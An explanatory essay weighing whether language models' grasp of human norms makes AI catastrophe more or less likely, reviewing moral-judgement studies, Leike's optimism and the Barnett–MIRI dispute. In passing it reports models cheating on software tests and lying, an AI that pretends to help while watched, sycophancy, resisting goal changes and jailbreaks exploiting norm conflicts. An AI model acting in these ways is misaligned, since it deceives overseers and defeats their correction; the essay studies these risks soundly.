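# Language Models' Grasp of Human Values as Evidence For and Against AI Danger

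## One observation about language models and two opposite conclusions

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Developers usually then train it further to answer questions and act as an assistant, as they did with the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the early 2020s, language models turned out to have a good grasp of human norms, meaning people's everyday judgements about what is right, acceptable, harmful or intended. Many people who study the dangers of AI had expected this ability to arrive later.

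Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from language models' grasp of human values. Some took it as a sign that powerful AI is near, which leaves less time to prepare and raises the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others took it as a sign that telling a machine what people value is easier than feared, which lowers that risk.

### How a model picks up norms from text

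Training begins with a stage called pre-training, in which the model predicts how passages from a very large body of human writing continue, one word or word fragment at a time. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true continuation becomes slightly more probable. Researchers call the resulting model a base model. The writing is full of moral content because people apologise, complain about their neighbours and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. A model that predicts such text well has to pick up regularities in what people approve of and what they resent, even if nobody marks the passages as moral or immoral.

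*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested how much moral knowledge is present at that point. It gave four base models true-or-false claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", drawn from a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. Simply asking the models produced weak results. The smaller of two Llama models barely beat chance, and the larger reached about 75% accuracy. The paper then applied an algorithm that uses no human answers. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can each predict from all the others. For all four models, these labels matched the human judgements at least 81% of the time, which was better than the assistant versions of the models did under ordinary questioning.

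Since the algorithm had no human answers to learn from, the knowledge very probably came from pre-training, though simply asking the models had failed to bring it out. The knowledge was also uneven, and two of the models reached only 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

A second stage of training turns the base model into an assistant. In 2023 the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described that year in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. People look at several answers from the model and pick the one they prefer, and their choices become a training signal. In practice, developers train a second network to predict these choices, and that network scores the model's answers. Leike had worked on RLHF for years, but its effect still surprised him. In another interview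 that summer, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he recalled that an early RLHF model was preferred to a base model a hundred times larger on real tasks that people wanted to pay for.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a study of compassion for animals in language models, describes a hypothesis that the second stage of training mainly changes the format of a model's output and leaves its deeper knowledge intact. The results of Alizadeh and colleagues fit that hypothesis, but the second stage changes more than format. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their assistant versions predicted more than 10,000 real human decisions in strategic games. In games of several rounds, where people retaliate and return favours, the base models were the better predictors by nearly ten to one. The assistants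 did better on one-shot textbook games, where people stay closer to what theory recommends. Assistant training therefore seems to shift a model's predictions towards how people are supposed to act and away from how they do act. The standards in that study are largely those of game theory, so it bears only loosely on moral norms.

### Alignment, and a wish granted literally

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Wood-Thomas (2022), in *AI Alignment and LLMs*, a Princeton lecture, compared the problem to that of the genie in the lamp. The best-known case is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, because he had not thought to mention other things he cared about a great deal.

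The value specification problem is how to give a machine an adequate account of what people value, which is distinct from making it act on that account. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) explains how the problem arises in machine learning. Developers choose an objective function, a formula that scores what the system does, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. The formula is only a proxy for what the developers want. If it counts gold and omits food, training will favour gold at the expense of food. LaCroix distinguishes this failure, known as "outer" misalignment, from "inner" misalignment, where the formula is right but the system's behaviour still departs from it.

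Language models are much less literal than the genie. *Alignment is Proven Tractable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a child asking a language model where to find the farm that the family dog went to. The model correctly inferred that it should send the child to their parents. It did not need a rule covering this case, and such a rule would be hard to write in advance.

Alignment requires an AI system to care about human values as well as represent them accurately. A con man may understand his victim's wishes better than the victim's family does, and use that understanding against the victim. Leike drew the same distinction in his conversation with AXRP, where he imagined a "really, really competent sociopath" that knows exactly what humans want and decides not to do it. He told 80,000 Hours that his team's job was to distinguish an AI system that truly wants to help from one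 that pretends to while people are looking. Because the two look the same under observation, a quiz on moral questions can show that a system knows human values but gives little evidence that it cares about them.

### The two readings, premise by premise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human intellectual work. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will match or exceed people at most work.

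1. Language models grasp human norms well, and did so earlier than many people expected.
2. Grasping human norms takes much of the general ability that AGI would need, so AI is further along than people thought.
3. If AI is further along, there is less time to solve the remaining problems of alignment and to build institutions that could manage the technology.
4. Less time to prepare makes a catastrophe more probable.
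5. Therefore, other things equal, the risk is higher than people thought.

The optimistic reading starts from the same place.

1. Language models grasp human norms well, and did so earlier than many people expected.
2. A model that grasps human norms contains an account of what people value, and developers can make use of it.
3. The lack of such an account was one of the obstacles to alignment.
4. When one obstacle shrinks, a catastrophe becomes less probable.
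5. Therefore, other things equal, the risk is lower than people thought.

LaCroix would reject the premise that the two readings share. He argues that language models learn the form of language without its meaning, that human readers supply the meaning, and that the models give no reason for optimism about alignment. But he allows that a merely functional understanding might be enough to solve some forms of misalignment. Both readings require only functional understanding, and the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues is evidence that models have a fair amount of it.

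The second premise of the pessimistic reading is less secure. LaCroix mentions the idea that language is "AI-complete", meaning that building a machine that truly mastered it would be about as hard as building human-level AI. If the same holds for norms, a model that has mastered them is close to AGI. But if norms are so well documented that any system can learn them from enough text, then a good grasp of them is little evidence that a model can plan, invent or do the other things AGI would have to do.

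Leike gave the clearest early statement of the optimistic reading in his December 2022 essay "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach", whose opening appears in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. He wrote that a few years earlier, the likely path to AGI had been to train agents from scratch in games and simulated environments. Such agents would have learned to survive and to win. Their makers would have had to write a human-aligned objective from nothing, and then probably teach the agents what a human society is. Language models made this much easier, he argued, because they "come preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", including detailed knowledge of human preferences and values.

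Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a good objection to Leike in July 2023. Filan had no compact specification in his own head of how a superintelligent AI should behave, so he asked how a model could extract one from his writings. Leike answered that it would not need to. A capable model could predict what Filan would say about one situation after another, and so tell whether people would like a given future. The big challenge, he said, was to get the system to act on what it knows. Leike thus defends the second premise by replacing the written formula with something like a well-informed adviser that developers can consult case by case.

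An adviser of this kind may become unreliable if another system is heavily optimised for its approval. Leike wrote in the 2022 essay that it was unclear whether optimising against such "fuzzy goals" works well in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz went further in his 2023 commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, arguing that language models provide only messy, imprecise versions of human values and make precision nearly impossible.

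Leike told AXRP that he put the chance that some version of OpenAI's plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. What models know about values can explain only part of the rise, because he gave four other reasons for his optimism and also credited the success of RLHF. His contrast between language models and game-playing agents also fits current models less well, because developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalled that some of the first results worried him, since one model often cheated on software tests and another lied a lot. He also reported that later models were much better aligned and said he was more optimistic than ever.

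### Why the readings do not contradict each other

Suppose a student learns from a single letter that her exam is in two weeks instead of four, and that it covers half as many chapters. The earlier date makes her more likely to fail, and the reduced material makes her less likely to. She has to work out how much each change matters to estimate her chances, and it would be odd to ask which one is the correct interpretation of the letter.

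The two readings stand in the same relation. One concerns when AGI will arrive (call this *t*) and the other concerns how difficult it is to specify human values (call this *d*). Both feed into the probability of catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) = the sum, over all combinations of *t* and *d*, of P(*t* and *d*) × P(catastrophe, given *t* and *d*)

The pessimistic reading moves probability towards earlier values of *t*, and the resulting change in estimated risk is the timeline effect. The optimistic reading moves probability towards easier values of *d*, and the resulting change is the specification effect. The net effect is the total change in estimated risk, counting all effects of the observation. Each reading reaches its conclusion "other things equal", which means it holds fixed the variable that the other reading revises. Both arguments can therefore be sound whether the net effect is positive,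 negative or close to zero.

Some people have held both views at once. *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, put the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 7%, down from earlier estimates that varied between about 10% and 40%. It also reported growing nervousness about how close human-level AI was. The post was responding to a year of developments in AI, and models' grasp of norms was at most one of them. Leike, who did most to state the optimistic reading, likewise warns in his 2026 essay that AI may soon speed up AI research, and that "we might not have much time" to learn how to align superintelligence. That warning is close to the third premise of the pessimistic reading.

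### How far an observation should move a belief

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose a man wakes up and sees a wet pavement. The chance of a wet pavement is about 95% if it rained in the night and perhaps 10% if it did not, so the likelihood ratio in favour of rain is 9.5. If he had thought the odds of rain were 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), he multiplies them by 9.5 and gets new odds of 9.5 to 4, a probability of about 70%. But if street cleaners hose the pavement every morning, it will be wet whether or not it rained, so the ratio is close to 1 and he learns almost nothing about the weather.

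Assessing the models' grasp of norms as evidence requires two likelihood ratios. One compares how probable the observation was if AGI is near with how probable it was if AGI is far off. The other compares how probable it was if values are easy to specify with how probable it was if they are hard to specify. The ratios may differ a lot in size, and people's surprise at the observation does not determine either one.

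How much a result should change someone's view of alignment depends on what they expected beforehand. Leike argued that the success of RLHF was evidence that alignment is easier than he had thought, since its failure would have been evidence against this. That reasoning is sound for someone who had been unsure whether RLHF would work. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* reproduces a reply from Paul Christiano, who had worked with Leike on the method. Christiano said that several of the developments Leike listed did not make him more optimistic, because he had strongly expected those things to work. He added that Leike had left out the matching list of things that had not yet worked well. Prior expectations were also at issue in a 2023 dispute over whether earlier writers on AI risk had predicted that machines would fail to understand human values.

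Judging the observation properly takes five steps, and the order matters because each one supplies something that the next one needs:

1. Describe what language models know about human norms, and where that knowledge fails.
2. Compare this with what earlier arguments predicted.
3. Estimate the specification effect and the timeline effect separately.
4. Combine them into a net effect.
5. Check for one-sided updating, which is revising one belief in the light of an observation while leaving out another that it also bears on.

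## Describing exactly what language models know about human norms

The statement that language models understand human values can mean four different things, each a stronger claim than the one before:

1. Models can predict what people will judge to be acceptable or wrong.
2. Models give sound verdicts when someone asks them about a case.
3. Models follow the intent of an instruction and not its letter.
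4. Models' verdicts stay sound when another system optimises hard against them, which means that it searches for whatever the verdicts rate most highly.

There is strong evidence that language models predict human norms accurately, at least for the United States. The evidence is mixed on whether they reach sound verdicts and follow intent, and mostly indirect and discouraging on optimisation.

### Early tests and their weaknesses

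Researchers at first tested language models' moral knowledge by scoring their answers against an answer key. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, pairs short written scenarios with labels based on human judgement, and a model scores a point for each label it matches. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model they trained further on collections of moral judgements. Delphi reproduced common intuitions well, but later work cited in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* suggested that these were the intuitions of liberal Western societies in particular, and that they ranked personal autonomy above community and the sacred.

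High scores on ethics tests were less impressive than they looked. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The experimenters could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

Predicting judgements is also a different skill from judging well, as Kilov and colleagues explain with an example from arithmetic. Many people wrongly believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat this mistake, so its predictive accuracy would not make it good at maths.

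### Predicting what people will judge

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between models and individual people, using everyday manners. It combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to produce 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. Several language models later estimated the average American rating for each scenario.

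GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and missed them by 0.68 points on average. They were closer to the group average than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Participants could only use whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers too, the model still beat 553 participants. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

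This comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who rated how appropriate each behaviour seemed to them, while the models had to estimate the average rating. A woman who knows that most passengers dislike whistling on the bus, but doesn't mind it herself, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report a shared standard rather than their personal taste. That is plausible, but only a test in which people also estimate the average could settle it. All four models' estimates closely matched the average ratings, and that result does not depend on the comparison with people.

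Participants found reading in church fairly appropriate, at 6.4, while GPT-4.5 rated it 2.7. The researchers suspect that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model's answer reflected the idea of someone reading alone during the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema much less appropriate than participants did, even though it is the considerate way to talk there. Some mistakes disappeared with newer models, but the models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, so a second model is a poor check on the first.

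Models might be useful wherever someone needs to know what ordinary people think. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes using them to estimate what the public considers reasonable, a standard that many legal cases depend on. Arbel tested the idea by repeating three published experiments, on negligence, consent and contract interpretation, with models as the participants.

Language models are much worse at predicting how societies differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. They asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average ratings, and its estimates made societies look too similar. They then preregistered the prediction that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would do the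 same, and all three did. In every model, the estimated differences between societies were on average less than half as large as the measured ones.

The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. Across societies, the correlation between estimated and measured ratings averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these, and worse on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. None of them reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia when asked in either English or Arabic.

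When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. The answers were not especially close to the ratings that Americans gave in the survey, so the default reflects the models' stylised picture of America. This slant was present before assistant training. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026) examined summaries written in 2021 by a base version of GPT-3. The summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for immigration control.

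The 90-society survey relied on convenience samples, with students making up 70% of the average society's sample, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues also can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Alizadeh and colleagues found that plain questions can miss moral knowledge that a model has, so both explanations are possible. Either way, a developer who asks a current model what people value will get a good account of the American average but a poor one of how much people differ.

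### Giving sound verdicts

Moral questions have no official answers, so researchers test whether a model's verdicts are sound by comparing them with people's, or by checking that they stay the same when only morally unimportant details change.

Nearly all models agree on very simple cases. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports a test of 21 models with 43,200 prompts. In each prompt, one person either helped or refused to help another, and the model had to call the first person good or bad. All but one small, old model approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing to help them. Both principles appear in the norms that theorists of cooperation had identified as the most cooperative.

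Realistic cases are harder. In the first of two experiments, Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people five questions about each of 12 published moral cases: which features mattered morally, how much each mattered, why, what to conclude, and what further information would help. Then 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people on any question, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

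In their second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words, and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. The gap was modest. For the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted statistics imply that assessors would prefer a lay person's answer about 59% of the time.

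Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the assessors rated their answers no higher than lay people's. Philosophers may have no advantage on such cases, or the assessors' votes may be too coarse to detect one. If the votes are too coarse, they are also an unreliable measure of the models.

A later study involving several of the same researchers, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), reached a more favourable result with newer models. The researchers had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then repeated the exercise with distracting material added, such as an emotional story, stray details or an unrelated conversation. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content stayed much the same, as measured by software that compares the meaning of texts. The test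 measures only stability, so a model that overlooked the same crucial fact both times would pass. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models do well on the cases without distractions.

A model that lists the same considerations each time may still reach different verdicts. The emotional stories came from an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, who found that such distractions could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, mention this among other findings that count against the models, including exaggerated versions of human cognitive biases in their moral decisions. The two results on distraction are compatible, because a model may name the right considerations every time while an irrelevant story changes how it weighs them.

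Zhu and Lazar think critics have underrated the models. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking schemes of 10 to 30 points each. Models had done poorly on it, with answers that typically covered 60–75% of the philosophers' points. But a marking scheme is supposed to list everything that might matter, which a good answer need not do. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, schemes by three leading models included 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

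They also found that 44% of the philosophers' marking points broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general. Rewriting them to fit the rule raised the models' original scores by an average of 18 points, so part of the models' apparent weakness came from a fault in the test.

Four models much smaller than the leading ones captured 81–86% of the philosophers' points, and one of them, with only 3 billion parameters, came within eight percentage points of the best model. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. Another possible explanation is that a long list of standard considerations will match most marking schemes, whoever writes the list. When the models had to write an actual analysis, the small ones scored 53–58% and the leading ones 68–72%. This suggests that putting considerations together for a particular case takes more ability than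 knowing which ones exist.

Good verdicts may also come from imitation. In 2026 Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence, the capacity to reach acceptable answers for appropriate moral reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their "facsimile problem", that a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further difficulties from the roadmap. Moral questions involve many interacting considerations, and a model can argue from several incompatible moral standpoints, so one good answer may not represent a settled view.

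Whether a model has the right reasons matters even to a developer who only wants good advice, because those reasons affect how well the model handles unfamiliar cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's authors works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant. If the model has only learned what acceptable answers look like, it may do well on familiar cases and fail on a patient whose situation nobody has written about. Advanced AI would probably raise many moral questions that nobody has written about, so this weakness matters more for AI safety than for advice on etiquette.

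### Following the intent of an instruction

People leave most of what they want unsaid when they give an instruction. A model that follows their intent has to fill in the rest, as in the earlier example of the family dog's farm.

Pre-training does not reliably teach a model to answer questions. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) notes that the original GPT-3, a base model, often responded to a question by repeating it or writing variations on it. Developers changed this by training models on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses, then applying RLHF.

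Models are less reliable when the unstated norms concern physical objects. Suppose a guest asks a robot for "the glass" when there is a clean one and a used one on the table. The robot needs a norm about serving guests to know which one the guest means. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests language models on such problems, drawn from tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving, and even the strongest models struggled to solve them consistently. Zhu and Lazar mention a similar result from a test with first-person video, where models that process images performed far worse than humans. People rarely write down where used glasses go, so text may contain less information about these norms than about moral ones.

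Intent is harder for a model to follow when the norms it has learned conflict. Developers generally train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. With a request for dangerous information, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, and a malicious user can disguise the request so that refusing it seems unhelpful. Millière argues that most successful attacks on language models exploit such conflicts. People can fall for similar tricks, but they can also consider which norm matters more in the situation. He thinks that current training gives models only shallow habits of responding well to particular kinds of prompt, and that the newer models that reason step by step before answering have not solved the problem.

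Millière's argument explains how models behave better than it explains what they know. A model that falls for a disguised request might still have said that refusing was right if someone had described the situation and asked. The attack would then show that the model failed to apply what it knew, which concerns the difference between knowing a norm and caring about it. But if the disguise keeps the model from recognising the conflict, its grasp of norms has a gap. A successful attack alone does not show which of these happened.

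### Verdicts under optimisation

Developers increasingly use one language model to score the output of another. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use people's preferences between answers as a substitute. It also reports that researchers are replacing human annotators with models, both to train AI systems and to evaluate them. In training, the system learns to produce answers that the scoring model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

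A small rate of error can have large effects in this setting. Suppose that one in every thousand possible answers is bad but receives a higher score than any good answer. Someone who takes a single answer at random will meet a bad one of this kind once in a thousand times. Now suppose that another system produces *n* answers and submits the one with the highest score. If *e* is the share of such bad answers, the chance that a bad one wins is

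1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 0.001 and *n* at 5,000, this comes to more than 99%. The judge is as accurate as before, but the search now finds its errors. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it shifts a system step by step towards whatever scores higher.

Judges make more errors than in this example. Kilov and colleagues (2026) report that strong judges agree with human preferences on general tests a little over 80% of the time. Some of the disagreement is systematic. Judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own, and the order in which they see two answers can affect the result. Judges trained specially for the role often do badly outside the settings they were trained for. Kilov and colleagues add that using one model to assess another's moral sensitivity assumes that the first model has the ability being tested, and they compare the practice to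 students marking each other's homework.

These figures probably overstate how reliable a judge is under optimisation, because they come from ordinary answers that nobody had tuned to please the judge. If an unrelated emotional story can shift a moral verdict by accident, a system that searches for ways to shift it should do better. Attackers already search for inputs that make models break their norms, and Millière reports that even the best models had no effective defence in 2025. Consulting several judges is only a limited help, because models share many of their errors. Human judges are also an imperfect safeguard, since training on human approval has produced sycophancy, which *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes as a tendency to favour answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones.

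None of these studies measured how quickly a model's moral verdicts became unreliable under powerful optimisation, so they cannot establish how much optimisation a good judge could withstand. Developers can limit the optimisation by stopping the search early or having people inspect the winning answers. Leike's doubts about optimising against "fuzzy goals" remain unresolved.

### The comparison with learned faces

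In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin the future. For example, an AI system that valued everything people value except variety might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She pointed to a website of computer-generated portraits where almost every face looked normal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learns from a lot of data makes smaller errors, spread over the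 whole. Grace suggested that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

Critics answered that she had picked the wrong part of the system. Many face generators of the time consisted of two networks trained together, a generator that produced images and a discriminator that scored how likely each image was to be a real photograph. The generator's output looks human because it stays close to the photographs. But the discriminator is the part that determines what counts as a face, and the image it scores highest need not be a face. The critics expected that repeatedly adjusting an image to raise its score would make it look strange and inhuman. Some stated this as a known fact, and one as a prediction without having tested it.

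Grace's defenders pointed out that nobody needs the most face-like image possible, since the generators work well without it. The critics replied that engineers avoid searching for that image because the search fails. Each side is right about a different use of what the system has learned. A language model that answers in the style of its training text resembles the generator, and Grace's comparison suggests that its errors will usually be small. A language model that scores the plans of a more powerful system resembles the discriminator. Current training uses models in both ways.

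The comparison with faces also makes values seem easier to judge than they are. People recognise faces almost perfectly and rarely disagree about them, but they are much worse at recognising a good future and disagree a great deal about what one would be. They would spot a monstrous face at a glance, but they might not notice that a plan that scores well would turn out badly.

### Which claim each reading needs

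The pessimistic reading treats models' grasp of norms as a sign of general ability. It depends on models having learned something difficult earlier than expected, and it is stronger if they can also reason about new cases and work out what people mean. It doesn't require their verdicts to stay accurate when another system is optimised against them. The optimistic reading requires an account of human values that developers can use, and how robust that account must be depends on the use. Accurate predictions may be enough if developers only consult a model about particular cases, as Leike suggested to Filan. But if they train a more powerful system to maximise the model's approval, the model's verdicts must stay accurate under that optimisation, which is the claim with the weakest support.

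| Claim | State of the evidence | Pessimistic reading (AI is nearer) | Optimistic reading (values are easier to specify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models predict people's judgements | Strong for the American average, weak for differences between societies | Needs it | Needs it |
| Models give sound verdicts | Good on clear cases, less steady when irrelevant material is present | Stronger with it | Needs it where developers rely on a model's own verdicts and not on its predictions of people's |
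| Models follow intent | Good in ordinary conversation, weaker with physical objects and conflicting norms | Stronger with it | Needs it where developers steer AI with ordinary instructions |
| Verdicts stay sound under optimisation | Mostly indirect and unfavourable | Does not need it | Needs it where the verdicts are a training target for a more powerful system |

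## Comparing the observation with what earlier arguments predicted

An observation counts against a view only if the view made it less likely. So whether language models' grasp of norms counts against the older arguments for AI risk depends on what those arguments led people to expect.

Many of the arguments came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Nate Soares later led it, and Rob Bensinger worked on its communications. In October 2023 all three publicly disagreed with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, about what MIRI had predicted. The dispute mixed together whether MIRI's writers had called value specification hard, whether they had called it the main difficulty, and whether they had expected machines to understand people only at a late stage.

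### Wishes, smiles and ghosts

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a chosen event happen without taking into account why anyone wants it. A man's mother is inside a burning building, and he asks the pump to move her far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he adds that she must be alive, she may come out horribly burned, and each further condition leaves something else out. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only with a genie that already judges outcomes as the wisher should. He wrote that the judgements a person would make have a finite description, but that it may be long.

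In May 2024 he added a note to the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He had meant the example to illustrate the algorithmic complexity of values, which is the length of the shortest program that could compute them. He is right about the example. It contains no AI, and the pump has no mind, so its failure can't be a forecast about what clever machines will understand. But the story shows how hard it is to write down what one wants, and many readers took it as part of the case that alignment is hard.

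The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making the result the basic motivation of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard indignantly replied, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* (2008), that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and that molecular pictures would certainly not fool it.

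Hibbard's reply is an early version of the optimistic reading of language models. Yudkowsky thought it missed the point, because examples don't settle where a category ends. Real smiles and pictures of smiles may both fit all the training data, and a machine that can tell them apart may still have a goal that covers both. In 2008 he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", using his term for safe and beneficial AI. Developers had to communicate the boundaries of categories such as "good", including in cases that people had not yet imagined and would have to argue about.

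Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, made this a general thesis. He argued that a phrase like "a positive outcome" seems simple because people only consider sensible ways of bringing it about and picture a humanlike ghost inside the machine interpreting their words. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, from a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much about AI, illustrates the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, such as life, knowledge, beauty and friendship. According to the thesis, nobody could encode that list in one page of Python.

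In 2013 Bensinger also used the image of the ghost, in a reply to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that an AI confused enough to misread "maximise human pleasure" would never become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a powerful AI would understand people well, but argued that its goals would come from code written earlier, when the programmers did not fully understand human values themselves. His slogan was that the genie knows but doesn't care. He added that if programmers wanted the young AI to adopt the right values once it was clever enough to work them out, they would have to write that instruction in code too, and "there's no ghost in the machine" to know what they mean by it.

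Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their brains. It might know that its programmers had meant something else, but it would still pursue the goal they had written. Bostrom also warned against waiting until an AI could easily understand human intentions before giving it the right goals, because by then it might resist having its goals changed.

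Both arguments assume an order of events. Developers fix the goals first, and the machine comes to understand people afterwards.

### The broom and the cauldron

Soares wrote in his paper on value learning that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also warned in the abstract that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda illustrates this with contraception. People have worked out that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but knowing this has not made them disapprove of contraceptives.

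In the agenda, MIRI also points out that nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a system can learn to do it from examples. MIRI hoped that a machine could learn human intentions in a similar way, so the success of learning over handwritten rules does not by itself contradict anything in the agenda.

Soares gave a talk in 2017 that became central to the later dispute. He used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI and said that the broom's objective left out many other things Mickey cared about. Another difficulty, he said, is that a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will use any spare resources to push that probability higher, because its objective gives it no reason to stop.

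A language model that can describe what Mickey cares about can help with the first of these difficulties by filling in the missing items. It is less obvious that this would help with the second, a system that pursues even a modest goal without limit. Bensinger said in 2023 that MIRI had used the cauldron to make this second point, and that it had nothing to do with machines being bad at language. The 99.9% example supports him, though Soares began with the missing items.

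Later in the talk, Soares said he thought it was critical both to design a good process for learning values and to make sure that the AI actually pursued whatever objective that process produced.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always distinguished understanding human values from caring about them. His argument was about something in between. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or keep quiet, so its understanding may be of no use to anyone else. Value specification, as he used the term, requires a function that developers can consult and that tells them how good an outcome is. His argument ran roughly as follows:

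1. An instruction can fail because it does not capture what its author wants, or because the recipient does not want to carry it out.
2. MIRI's writers said that both problems would be hard to solve for AI.
3. A function that people can consult, and that judges outcomes much as ordinary people do, would solve the problem of capturing what people want.
4. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions, generally does what people mean, and states its judgements where people can read them.
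5. Its successors will therefore soon provide an adequate function of this kind, where "adequate" means about as good as a human.
6. So value specification is easier than MIRI's writers suggested, and they should become more optimistic about alignment.

Barnett did not say that MIRI had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he called that characterization a straw man. Nor did he claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, that value specification was completely solved, or that alignment as a whole is easy. He set aside Yudkowsky's separate thesis that value is fragile. He thought it mattered far more whether MIRI's current arguments were right than whether its old ones had been.

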